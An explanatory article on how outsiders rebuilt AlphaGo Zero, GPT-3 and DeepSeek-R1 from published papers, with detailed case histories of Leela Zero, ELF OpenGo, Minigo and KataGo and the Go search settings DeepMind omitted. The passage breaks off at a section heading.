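# Open reconstructions of frontier AI systems from their published descriptions

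## What the original papers described and what they left out

An open reconstruction of an AI system, or rebuild for short, is an attempt by outsiders to build a working system of the same kind and strength as one they know mainly from its published paper. They lack some or all of the original program code, training data and finished system.

Most of the well-documented attempts were based on one of three systems. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Volunteers then built Leela Zero, and Facebook built ELF OpenGo. In May 2020 OpenAI described the language model GPT-3, and the volunteer collective EleutherAI, the BigScience collaboration (with BLOOM) and Meta (with OPT) worked toward an open equivalent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before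 it answers, and many groups soon set out to reproduce its training. These cases provide evidence of how far a published description enables others to rebuild a system.

All three systems are neural networks, which are formulas whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the system without repeating the training. Builders choose other numbers, called hyperparameters, themselves. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

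### AlphaGo Zero

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero learned by repeatedly playing against itself and training on the results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win.

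1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move the program runs a search. It explores 1,600 lines of play from the current position, using the network to suggest moves and to judge the positions that result, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts are usually a much better guide to a good move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays the game to its end, and the rules of Go determine the winner.
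4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search counts and its forecast comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network goes back into the search, which now finds better moves, which make better training data.

In step 4, training minimises (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p**, plus a small penalty on large weights, where *z* is the actual result, *v* is the forecast, **π** is the probabilities from the search and **p** is those from the network. The first term penalises wrong forecasts and the second penalises disagreement with the search. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and it takes over generating games only if it wins more than 55% of them.

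DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. The first network had 20 blocks (a block is a group of layers) and trained for about three days on 4.9 million games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The second network had 40 blocks and trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

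Silver and colleagues describe their method very fully. They specify the network layer by layer and give the learning rates, the batch size of 2,048 positions, the pool of the latest 500,000 games that training samples from, and the random noise that keeps the games varied. They also report what amounts to an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to measure its contribution, so a rebuilder can see which parts to copy with care. Replacing the older style of network with the new one gained over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and merging two separate networks into one gained around 600 more.

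Silver and colleagues left out the values of their search settings and the number of machines that played the training games. They say they tuned the settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run, but they do not give the results, even for the constant that governs how widely the search explores. They mention 64 graphics processors (GPUs) for adjusting the weights. They also mention a single machine with four of Google's own AI chips, but that is what the finished program needed to play, which takes far less computing than training. At 0.4 seconds a move and, say, 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games take almost 400 million seconds of play, so to finish in three days, about 1,500 games had to be in progress at any moment.

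DeepMind released neither code nor weights. Its public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), offered the paper and a set of game records for download. The training games are also missing, but anyone with the method and enough hardware can generate new ones.

### GPT-3

A language model like GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. GPT-3's training consisted entirely of repeating this procedure over 300 billion tokens. A model trained only this way, without further training to follow instructions or reason, is called a base model. GPT-3 was remarkable because users could give it a few worked examples of a task and it would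 often complete the next one correctly, with no change to its weights.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, present the method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model's predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights (the usual word for the count is parameters) against GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Those two published figures, parameters and tokens, are enough to estimate the training compute:

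6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Brown and colleagues get 3.14 × 10²³ because they start from a more exact 174.6 billion parameters and leave out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to do this many. The formula counts only the arithmetic of one successful run, so it excludes crashes, restarts, trial runs and the time chips spend waiting for data.

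Brown and colleagues give a long and usable list of settings. It covers eight model sizes, from 125 million parameters up, with the layer count, batch size and learning rate for each. It also includes the settings of the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the schedule by which the learning rate rises and falls. However, some layers of the network connect each token only to its neighbours, and Brown and colleagues do not say how many neighbours.

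About 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI cut from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by filtering for quality and removing near-duplicates. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes the filter's formula. Another 22% came from pages that OpenAI had collected by following links, and 3% from English Wikipedia. The remaining 16% or so (the shares are rounded) came from Books1 and Books2, which the paper describes only as "two internet-based books corpora", too little for an outsider to reassemble them. OpenAI also tried to remove passages that occur in the test questions, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. Someone who followed the stated method exactly would therefore end up with slightly different data.

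OpenAI did not release the training code or the weights. The GPT-3 paper shows how much work went into the code mainly through its list of contributions, where single lines credit people with writing fast low-level GPU routines, making the memory savings that allowed half-precision arithmetic, devising a scheme for splitting the model across chips, and tuning OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models efficiently. The paper explains little of this work and does not give the number of GPUs. At a workshop on GPT-3 summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant compared training at this scale to a particle accelerator experiment, which takes many people with different kinds of expertise.

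### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1 was trained from a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The core of the training is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model tries problems and a rule or a program checks whether its answers are right. The researchers first used this method alone, to make a model they named R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded answers that matched the known solution or, for code, passed tests, and gave a further reward for using the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but over 10,400 steps its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer.

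R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more training stages for the released R1. It first trained the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the original base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning combined problems whose answers could be checked with rewards from other models that judged helpfulness and safety. Most of the extra stages went into making the model pleasant to use and able to handle a wider range of tasks. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

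Guo and colleagues put the cost of all this at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, but that excludes training the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. That model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula above to the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the figure for GPT-3.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. The weights of AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 were not released. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1 on the day it appeared, or use it for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into six smaller models from other developers and released those too. Outsiders therefore didn't need to rebuild R1 to get a strong reasoning model, and only the training process remained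 to be reproduced.

DeepSeek withheld the training code and the full sets of questions and solutions. Guo and colleagues do describe the data by type and number, but their figures are not quite consistent. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, at a stated 1.6 passes through the data, which works out to a set of about 208,000 questions. The inventory lists fewer than 90,000 with checkable answers. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one in the inventory, but readers can't tell. DeepSeek also expanded the paper after the release, so the groups working in early 2025 may not have had all of these settings.

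### The disclosures compared

| | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Full | Full in outline, by reference to GPT-2 | Full, for the stages after the base model |
| Architecture | Layer by layer | Sizes of eight models; one detail of the attention layers missing | Open to inspection through the weights |
| Hyperparameters | Training settings given, key search settings missing | Most given | Most given in the expanded paper |
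| Training data | Not released, but anyone can generate more | Not released; two book collections unidentified | Types and counts; full sets not released |
| Training code | No | No | No |
| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Hardware for training | 64 GPUs for adjusting weights; machines for self-play not stated | Type of GPU, not the number; total FLOP given | 512 GPUs, with hours and cost |

The training code row is the same for every system, since outsiders always had to write the software that runs the method on hundreds of chips, or find it elsewhere. The data row varies more than the entries "released" and "not released" suggest. Someone rebuilding a Go system needs only computing time to replace the missing games. Someone rebuilding GPT-3 has to collect and clean hundreds of billions of tokens and will never know how close the result is to the original. With R1, the model writes its own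 solutions, but people still have to find hard questions whose answers a program can check.

### Degrees of success

People who announce that they have reproduced a system can mean quite different things.

- **The method runs.** The outsiders' program carries out the published procedure and something improves: the Go player beats its earlier selves, or the language model's predictions get better.
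- **The effect appears at small scale.** This is a small-scale reproduction, a run that shows the same effect as the original with a much smaller model, budget or task. A small model that starts to solve arithmetic puzzles after training with checkable rewards would count.
- **The original's strength is matched.** Only this completes a rebuild.

A small-scale reproduction is evidence that the authors described their method correctly, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could build the full system, because the difficulty of large runs often comes from their size. But the original teams also started with smaller models. DeepSeek tried its method on a model of 30 billion parameters before it committed to the large one.

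Whether outsiders can tell that they have matched the original depends on what its builders released. R1 is easy to check because anyone can run it and the copy on the same questions. OpenAI published GPT-3's scores on dozens of tests at eight model sizes, so a group that reaches only 13 billion parameters can still compare its model with OpenAI's model of that size. AlphaGo Zero is hard to check because outsiders cannot play against it, and its rating of 5,185 comes from a tournament that DeepMind held among its own programs and a few older ones. The older programs that outsiders can play are thousands of points weaker, so beating them proves very little.

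### Whether a paper can transmit a capability

Research on laser building in the 1970s gave reason to doubt that a paper is enough to reproduce a device. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. Collins explains in *The TEA Set* (1974) that the case suited his purpose because success was easy to recognise, since the laser either worked or didn't. The device was also modest. Its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet laboratories that worked from written instructions alone failed. They succeeded after visits to, or long exchanges with, people who already had a working laser. Even those people were not aware of everything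 they did that made the laser work.

Know-how of this kind, which practitioners have but don't or can't easily write down, is called tacit knowledge. A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), distinguishes several varieties. Some knowledge is concealed, because the journal had no room or the authors wanted to keep a trick to themselves. Some is left out because the authors don't realise that readers need it, and some because the authors have never noticed it themselves. Collins's example was a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. Western laboratories managed to repeat it only in 1999, some 20 years later, after Russian and Scottish physicists had worked in each other's laboratories. Collins also noted that even a poor description helps readers, because they learn that the thing is possible and so keep trying. One physicist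 said of another type of laser that "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it".

Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that people cannot reproduce a capability from papers alone. The rival view is that a clear algorithm and enough compute are sufficient, and all three papers contain some support for it. AlphaGo Zero's training ran without human intervention. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's exact proportions, within a broad range, made little difference to how well it predicts. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to R1's reasoning was hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and sufficient compute. But these are judgments about why a method works from teams that already had it working, and such teams are badly placed to notice what they know but haven't written down. Guo and colleagues also report a result that supports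 the hypothesis. They tried PPO, an older and widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and it did considerably worse than their own when one of PPO's coefficients was at its usual default. After they changed that coefficient, PPO did nearly as well.

The analogy with lasers is also imperfect because a training program, unlike manual skill, is completely written down, and a copy of it does what the original does. Much of what was tacit in the laboratories Collins studied would, in AI, be in a file that the company chose not to publish. Collins would call this concealed knowledge, and outsiders may be able to recover it by trial and error.

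The views predict different histories. If the algorithm and compute are enough, a group should succeed about as fast as it can get the chips. If the lasers are the better comparison, groups with plenty of chips should still get stuck until they talk to someone from the original team. If the missing pieces are mostly ordinary settings and unpublished code, rebuilders should spend months on failed runs and then succeed without talking to the original team.

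## Case reports of AlphaGo Zero rebuilt by volunteers and companies

Within three years of the AlphaGo Zero paper, volunteers and companies had released at least six open Go programs that used its method. Most of the evidence about them comes from case reports, each describing a single attempt and usually written by the people who made it. These reports can show that a rebuild is possible and what it required, but not how often rebuilds fail, because people who abandon an attempt rarely write about it.

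### Pascutto's estimate

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian engineer, had already written Deep Sjeng, a championship-winning chess program, and Leela, a Go program. On 20 October 2017, two days after DeepMind published its paper, he reported in *Zero performance*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, that he had reconstructed the full 40-block network in standard software (Pascutto, 2017). DeepMind's layer-by-layer description was evidently complete enough for an experienced outsider to do this in two days.

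He then measured how fast the network ran on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end consumer graphics card. The card evaluated eight positions at a time and got through 2,000 such batches in 93 seconds. AlphaGo Zero's search needs about 1,600 evaluations before each move, or 200 batches, so one move would take 9.3 seconds. DeepMind had reported 0.4 seconds. Pascutto assumed that a game lasts around 200 moves and used the number of games in DeepMind's 40-day run:

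29 million games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

He had first guessed seven years, because the paper mentions 64 GPUs, and 64 GPUs running for 40 days do as much work as one GPU running for seven years. The new figure was so much worse that he asked the list's readers to tell him he had missed a factor of 100.

He hadn't. The 64 GPUs only adjusted the weights. For the unstated number of machines that played the games, the same sum at DeepMind's speed gives a rough figure:

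29 million games × 200 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 40 days ≈ 670 machines

The true number was probably higher. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, take the 0.4 seconds to be the speed of the 20-block network. A 40-block network needs about twice as long, which would double the estimate to about 1,340. Within hours of Pascutto's post, another member of the list passed on an estimate from Reddit of thousands of TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Readers therefore knew the missing figure roughly almost at once, but they still lacked the machines.

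Pascutto's timings also showed that playing games took nearly all the computing time. His card could carry out the 1,000 training steps between two tests of the network in about four and a half hours, but it would need 8.5 days to play the 400 games of each test. Strangers can easily share the work of playing games, since a game requires only a copy of the current network.

### Leela Zero

Pascutto expected to find ten volunteers, or 80 with luck, so the project would still take at least 20 years. Another programmer on the list, Álvaro Begué, suggested starting with a smaller network. Halving the number of blocks halves the arithmetic. Halving the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer cuts the arithmetic by another factor of four, because each filter takes input from every filter in the layer below. Pascutto proposed 400 evaluations per move instead of 1,600, a further factor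 of four. Together these changes reduce the computation per game by a factor of 32 and the total time from 1,700 years to 53. A small network also learns faster, so it would not need 29 million games to become useful. Once it stopped improving, the project could train a larger network on the games already played.

Pascutto published the program, Leela Zero, on 25 October, a week after the paper appeared. He described it in the instructions as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" that lacked only the weights. He also added one input to correct a small flaw in DeepMind's design, which let the network detect the edge of the board slightly more easily when it played black.

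The public training run began on 10 November 2017 with a network of a single block. Each volunteer ran a program that fetched the current network, played games with it in the background and uploaded every finished game to a central server. The project trained new networks on these games. A new network replaced the current one only if it passed much the same test that DeepMind had used.

Far more people joined than Pascutto had expected. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), he put the usual number at over 500. Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reports about 500 a day, with at least 200 connected at any time. Early in the run, a participant in the forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* counted 288 computers producing a total of 2,383 games an hour. At that rate, 29 million games would take about 17 months,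 although the games counted came from a small, fast network.

David Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that bugs slowed Leela Zero's learning during the first 10% to 15% of its run. Anonymous volunteers could also send in bad data. SAI, a later volunteer project of the same kind, required volunteers to register so that its developers could contact anyone whose computer uploaded wrong data.

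Even so, Leela Zero had beaten strong professionals by early April 2018, five months into the run. Xinhua reports that it beat players including national champions on a Chinese Go platform, but still made some very amateurish mistakes. On 28 April it came third in a tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou, behind two programs from the Chinese company Tencent. In May Pascutto told the European Go Federation he was sure it had surpassed humans. These months are the project's best evidence of what outsiders could do with donated computers and DeepMind's publications, because the volunteers did not yet have a stronger program's games to learn from.

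The project's own graph of its progress is much weaker evidence. It added up the rating gained at each change of network, and by May 2018 the total was about 11,000 Elo points, more than twice AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185. In the forum thread *LZ's progression* (2018), one user compared such totals with direct play. Since mid-April, eleven new networks had each replaced the one before by beating it in a test match. Multiplying the odds from those matches implied that the newest network should beat the oldest in 93% of games, a gain of about 455 Elo points. When he played 100 games between them, the newest won 78, a gain of about 220 points.

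Bad luck in a sample of 100 games is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Other users offered better explanations. A network replaces its predecessor only after a good result, so part of each recorded gain is luck. The new network may also have learned to exploit its predecessor's particular weaknesses without getting much better against other opponents.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook had far more computing power. On 2 May 2018, Tian and Zitnick released the code and weights of ELF OpenGo, which had already beaten top professionals (*Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, 2018). They had started earlier that year, so the work took at most four months. Training took two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, according to Uberdude's forum post *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*.

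This first version, which the team later called the prototype, played five games against each of four South Korean professionals, whose world ranks were 3, 5, 23 and 30. It won all 20. The program ran on a single GPU and took about 50 seconds a move, enough for roughly 80,000 evaluations, while the humans had unlimited time. Most games lasted three to four hours. Facebook paid the players and offered them substantial extra money for a win. According to the release notes from PyTorch, the Facebook software project that hosted the code, a weaker early version of the network played the first two games.

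On 3 May Facebook ran 1,000 games between the ELF OpenGo prototype and Leela Zero's network of 25 April, with 50 seconds a move and the same type of GPU on each side. Two games failed for technical reasons. ELF OpenGo won 980 of the remaining games and lost 18, which corresponds to a lead of about 700 Elo points. The result reflects computing power at least as much as skill in following DeepMind's papers. Leela Zero's network was still improving. It had 15 blocks of 192 filters against the prototype's 20 blocks of 224, so it did only about half as much arithmetic per position.

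Facebook's programmers changed the code while the prototype was training, so they could not have recreated the model by running the code again. Tian and colleagues therefore describe it as not reproducible. This weakens the prototype as evidence, though it was still the strongest direct evidence that anyone outside DeepMind had built a superhuman player.

They then trained a new network from scratch, with 20 blocks of 256 filters, the size of DeepMind's three-day network. Some 2,000 GPUs played about 20 million games, while eight more adjusted the weights over 1.5 million training steps. Facebook's accounts differ on how long this took. Tian and colleagues give nine days in their introduction and around 16 days in their description of the run. A Facebook project page gives two weeks, though that may refer to the prototype. Tian and colleagues also report that 1,000 training steps typically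 took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 1.5 million steps take between 10 and 16 days, so the nine-day figure looks too low.

The new network beat the prototype in about 60% of games by the end of training. It did not play the professionals itself. Tian and colleagues infer that it is superhuman because it is stronger than the prototype, which was already superhuman.

Facebook could also work from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, which DeepMind published in December 2017. The paper describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero drops the 400-game tests and always generates games with the latest network, so its machines never have to stop and wait for test results. Facebook began with the older procedure and then switched, which gave it more than five times as many games from the same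 hardware. DeepMind also disclosed that it used 5,000 TPUs to play AlphaZero's games. The new paper omitted the same search settings as the first, so Facebook had to choose its own.

Facebook (2019) released the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks alongside the new network. It acknowledged that most researchers lacked the computing power to reproduce the results, even with the code.

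### Leela Zero after ELF

Because both projects had copied DeepMind's network design, Leela Zero's program could run ELF's weights. Within about a week of Facebook's release, users had tested them against Leela Zero's best network, and ELF won about 94% of games. Leela Zero's volunteers also began to generate games with ELF's network, and those games became part of Leela Zero's training data, which was a form of distillation.

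A post in the *Leela Zero progress thread*, on another Go forum, reports that someone later trained a 40-block network on a mixture of ELF's and Leela Zero's games, that it matched an updated version of ELF, and that the project then used the network's games to speed up the training of its 20-block networks. Leela Zero eventually overtook ELF. Wu tested networks from across Leela Zero's history and found that the last several were well ahead of ELF's final version. However, they had twice as many blocks, and he gave both sides the same number of evaluations rather than the same time.

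Leela Zero's strength after May 2018 therefore doesn't show what the volunteers could have built from the paper alone. Wu thinks ELF's games probably made Leela Zero learn faster, but he did not try to estimate by how much. The two projects together are still good evidence about DeepMind's publications, because ELF had learned only from its own games and Leela Zero did not use DeepMind's code or weights.

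The Leela Zero run stalled at the end of 2019. Sigaty (2019), in *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020*, relayed Pascutto's announcement that 500,000 games had produced no better network. Pascutto wrote that he did not have the time or energy for a second run and planned to close the server at the end of January. Three new networks appeared within a week, and the server stayed up until 15 February 2021, more than three years into the project.

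### Minigo and the programs the rebuilders already had

Go enthusiasts built Minigo using computing resources from Google, DeepMind's sister company. According to the Minigo instructions, the project was independent of DeepMind, and its developers valued readable code over playing strength. *Minigo* (2019), a workshop paper, reports that ten days of training on 800 TPUs produced a program strong enough to play evenly with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

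That is 22 TPU-years, compared with the 41 that Wu estimates for AlphaZero's main Go run, though the chips may not have been equally fast. The ten days cover one successful run. The project's instructions refer to at least 14 numbered versions of its models, so the developers had already had a good deal of practice.

Minigo's developers also started with a working Go program, MuGo, which was Brian Lee's reconstruction of the first AlphaGo. Pascutto had Leela, and Facebook's team had DarkForest, which Tian had helped write in 2015. Tencent, which released the open program PhoenixGo, also had a private one, FineArt. These groups already knew how to write a fast search, handle the rules and test whether a change had made a program stronger. Pascutto told the European Go Federation that he had learned from an earlier chess program that testing everything matters far more than complicated ideas.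 The rebuilds therefore show what experts in computer Go could do with DeepMind's papers, but are little evidence of how a competent programmer new to the field would have fared.

### KataGo

David Wu began KataGo as a personal project, and his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, later supplied computing power. The main run Wu describes used at most 28 GPUs for 19 days, or about 1.4 GPU-years. He puts ELF's run at about 74 GPU-years, counting only the 13 to 14 days of training that produced Facebook's final network. KataGo still beat ELF, winning 239 of 400 games with 1,600 evaluations a move on each side, and 246 and 254 of 400 in two matches with equal thinking time.

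Wu kept AlphaGo Zero's basic loop and changed how much the network learns from each game. AlphaGo Zero searches at length before every move. Long searches provide good examples of which moves to consider, but each game has only one result, so a network learning to predict the winner would benefit more from more games played quickly. KataGo searches at length on a quarter of its turns, trains only on those positions, and plays the other turns quickly.

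Another change is that KataGo's network predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board, as well as the winner. Suppose a player loses because it misjudged one corner. Training the network only on the result gives it no information about which part of the board was misjudged. Training it on the ownership of every point as well directs most of the correction to that corner.

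To measure what each change contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in runs of about two days. He tested six changes or groups of changes. Each had sped up learning by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.65, and together these factors multiply to about nine. KataGo's total advantage over ELF, which reflects all the differences between the two projects, was a factor of about 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains and that differences in software and hardware explain some of the remaining gap, but he lacked the resources to repeat ELF's run and check.

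KataGo is weaker evidence than ELF on whether the AlphaGo Zero paper was sufficient, because Wu could draw on earlier open projects. He started with a small network and enlarged it in stages, as the Leela Zero project had. He also took a search rule from Leela Zero and a setting from SAI, and he could test KataGo against ELF. But KataGo does show that the method didn't need most of the computing that made it so hard to repeat in 2017. Wu adds that several people have used his code to reach strong amateur level or better within days on a single GPU.

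KataGo also began accepting training games from volunteers in November 2020. According to its training site, 1,385 people had contributed more than 93 million games by April 2026, over three times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its 40-day run.

### Judging strength without the original

Only DeepMind could arrange games against AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders had to rely on indirect comparisons. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

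Elo ratings do not help much in comparing Leela Zero with AlphaGo Zero. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other, but the scale has no fixed zero point, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in a group changes none of the predictions. Putting the two programs on one scale would require games between them, or games by both against a common opponent of similar strength.

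ELF's 20 straight wins against human professionals are good evidence that it was at least about 300 Elo points stronger than the players it met. A program with that lead would win about 86% of its games and have about a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row. The wins do not establish that ELF equalled AlphaGo Zero, because human professionals are too weak for their losses to show whether its lead was 300 points or 1,500.

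Tian and colleagues describe ELF as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks. ELF was the same size and used almost the same method, and its predecessor had beaten every opponent Facebook could find. But ELF played 20 million games in training, against 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, so even if the two were equally strong, ELF needed about four times as many games.

It is even harder to compare the reconstructions' strength with that of the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero. In the *Leela Zero progress thread*, one user noted that Leela Zero had played 11.4 million games and concluded from DeepMind's chart of AlphaGo Zero's progress that it was probably about as strong as AlphaGo Master. Another user replied that the chart's axis seemed to show days rather than games, and that Leela Zero had also learned from Facebook's games. KataGo has since trained for years longer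 than any of these systems and may well be stronger than AlphaGo Zero was.

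## Settings missing from the Go papers and how they were recovered

To rebuild AlphaGo Zero, outsiders had to choose values for settings that DeepMind had left out of its papers. Tian and colleagues listed these gaps in a table that compares ELF OpenGo with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They put a question mark wherever they found DeepMind's description missing or ambiguous. There are six question marks, in four rows:

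| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | ? | ? | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss constant | ? | ? | 1 |
| Replay buffer (recent games kept for training) | 500,000 | ? | 500,000 |
| Self-play machines | ? | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |

The missing settings in the last two rows caused little trouble. ELF's developers copied AlphaGo Zero's replay buffer, and anyone could roughly estimate the number of machines from the published number of games.

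The number of machines affects the budget and also determines how many new games arrive for each training step. Tian and colleagues put this figure at about 7 for AlphaGo Zero, 30 for AlphaZero and 13 for ELF. ELF trained worse when the figure fell well below 10, probably because the network overfitted, learning the peculiarities of the games in the buffer. AlphaGo Zero evidently worked with 7, so the safe minimum must depend on other details of the system.

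### The exploration constant

The search before each move builds a tree of possible continuations. Each evaluation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet judged. At every position *s* along the way, the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √(Σ*N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

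Programmers call this rule PUCT. Its symbols have the following meanings:

- *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move *a* so far.
- *P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the network gives the move before any search.
- *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Σ*N*(*s*,*b*) is the total over all moves *b* from that position.
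- *c*, often written c_puct, is the exploration constant.

The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well, and the second is larger for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. The constant sets the balance between them.

Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times, so the square root of the visit count is 10. Values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A has *P* = 0.4, 79 visits and an average value of 0.60. Move B has *P* = 0.2, 9 visits and an average value of 0.45. The second term is then 0.05*c* for A and 0.2*c* for B. With *c* = 0.5, A scores 0.625 and B scores 0.55, so the search explores A. With *c* = 1.5, A scores 0.675 and B scores 0.75, so it explores B. The two moves tie at *c* = 1.

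If the constant is too low, the program may never find that B is better than it first appeared. If it is too high, the program spreads its evaluations over many moves and looks less far ahead along each. The constant also affects training, because the network is trained to match the search's visit counts.

Tian and colleagues chose 1.5 in preliminary experiments. They then compared three values in shortened training runs, measuring each network against their prototype, and 1.5 did best. Testing three values can locate the best setting only roughly, and the strength of ELF's networks fluctuated considerably during training even with fixed settings, but the developers needed only a value that worked.

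DeepMind's PUCT constant might not have been the best one for the reconstructions anyway. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) reports matches between copies of a Go program with different constants. A constant of 0.1 did well in very short searches, and the best value rose as the searches got longer. To allow for this, the paper replaces the square root in the PUCT formula with a higher power. At 1,600 evaluations, its fitted formula is equivalent to a constant of about 0.33. ELF used a much higher constant, 1.5, for the same number of evaluations in self-play, so the best value must also depend on features of a program other than search length.

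### Virtual loss

Chips run a neural network most efficiently when they evaluate many positions at once, so Go programs search the tree with several threads in parallel. With PUCT alone, the threads would all follow the same path, because the visit counts and averages don't change until an evaluation comes back. To prevent this, the program applies a virtual loss. It counts a thread's path as a defeat while the thread waits for its result, which makes other threads more likely to take a different path. The virtual loss constant sets the size of this penalty.

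DeepMind mentioned the technique without giving the constant. Tian and colleagues chose 1 because it has a natural meaning, one pending visit counted as one loss. They then had their prototype play against copies of itself that used other values:

| Virtual loss constant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a constant of 1 | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

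The obvious guess for the constant turned out to be a good one. Halving it made almost no difference, but doubling it lowered playing strength by about 130 Elo points, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it by about 220. The win rates fall at 2, rise at 3 and fall again at 5, so differences of a few percentage points may be chance. These matches also test only how well a finished network plays with each setting, not how well a new one would train.

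Other developers worked out the missing details in their own ways. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) collects the virtual loss code from several open game programs, including ELF and Leela Zero, and finds that most of them modified the standard formula. The Go program AQ used two versions of virtual loss for two kinds of evaluation.

### Two training procedures compared

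Tian and colleagues, who developed ELF, also compared AlphaGo Zero's training procedure with AlphaZero's, which drops the 400-game tests. DeepMind had not isolated the effect of this change. Tian's team used each procedure to train a small network of 5 blocks and 64 filters from scratch for 12 hours. The network trained with AlphaZero's procedure won all 100 games against the other.

A self-play game took around an hour on ELF's GPUs, but a new network was ready every 10 to 15 minutes. In ELF's version of the older procedure, machines discarded unfinished games whenever a new network took over. The newer procedure let them continue those games with the new network, so ELF produced five times as many games on the same machines. DeepMind's TPUs played faster, so DeepMind presumably lost less to the older procedure. But a group that had followed the AlphaGo Zero paper faithfully on ordinary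 GPUs would have wasted most of its computing power.

### Faults that weaken a program without stopping it

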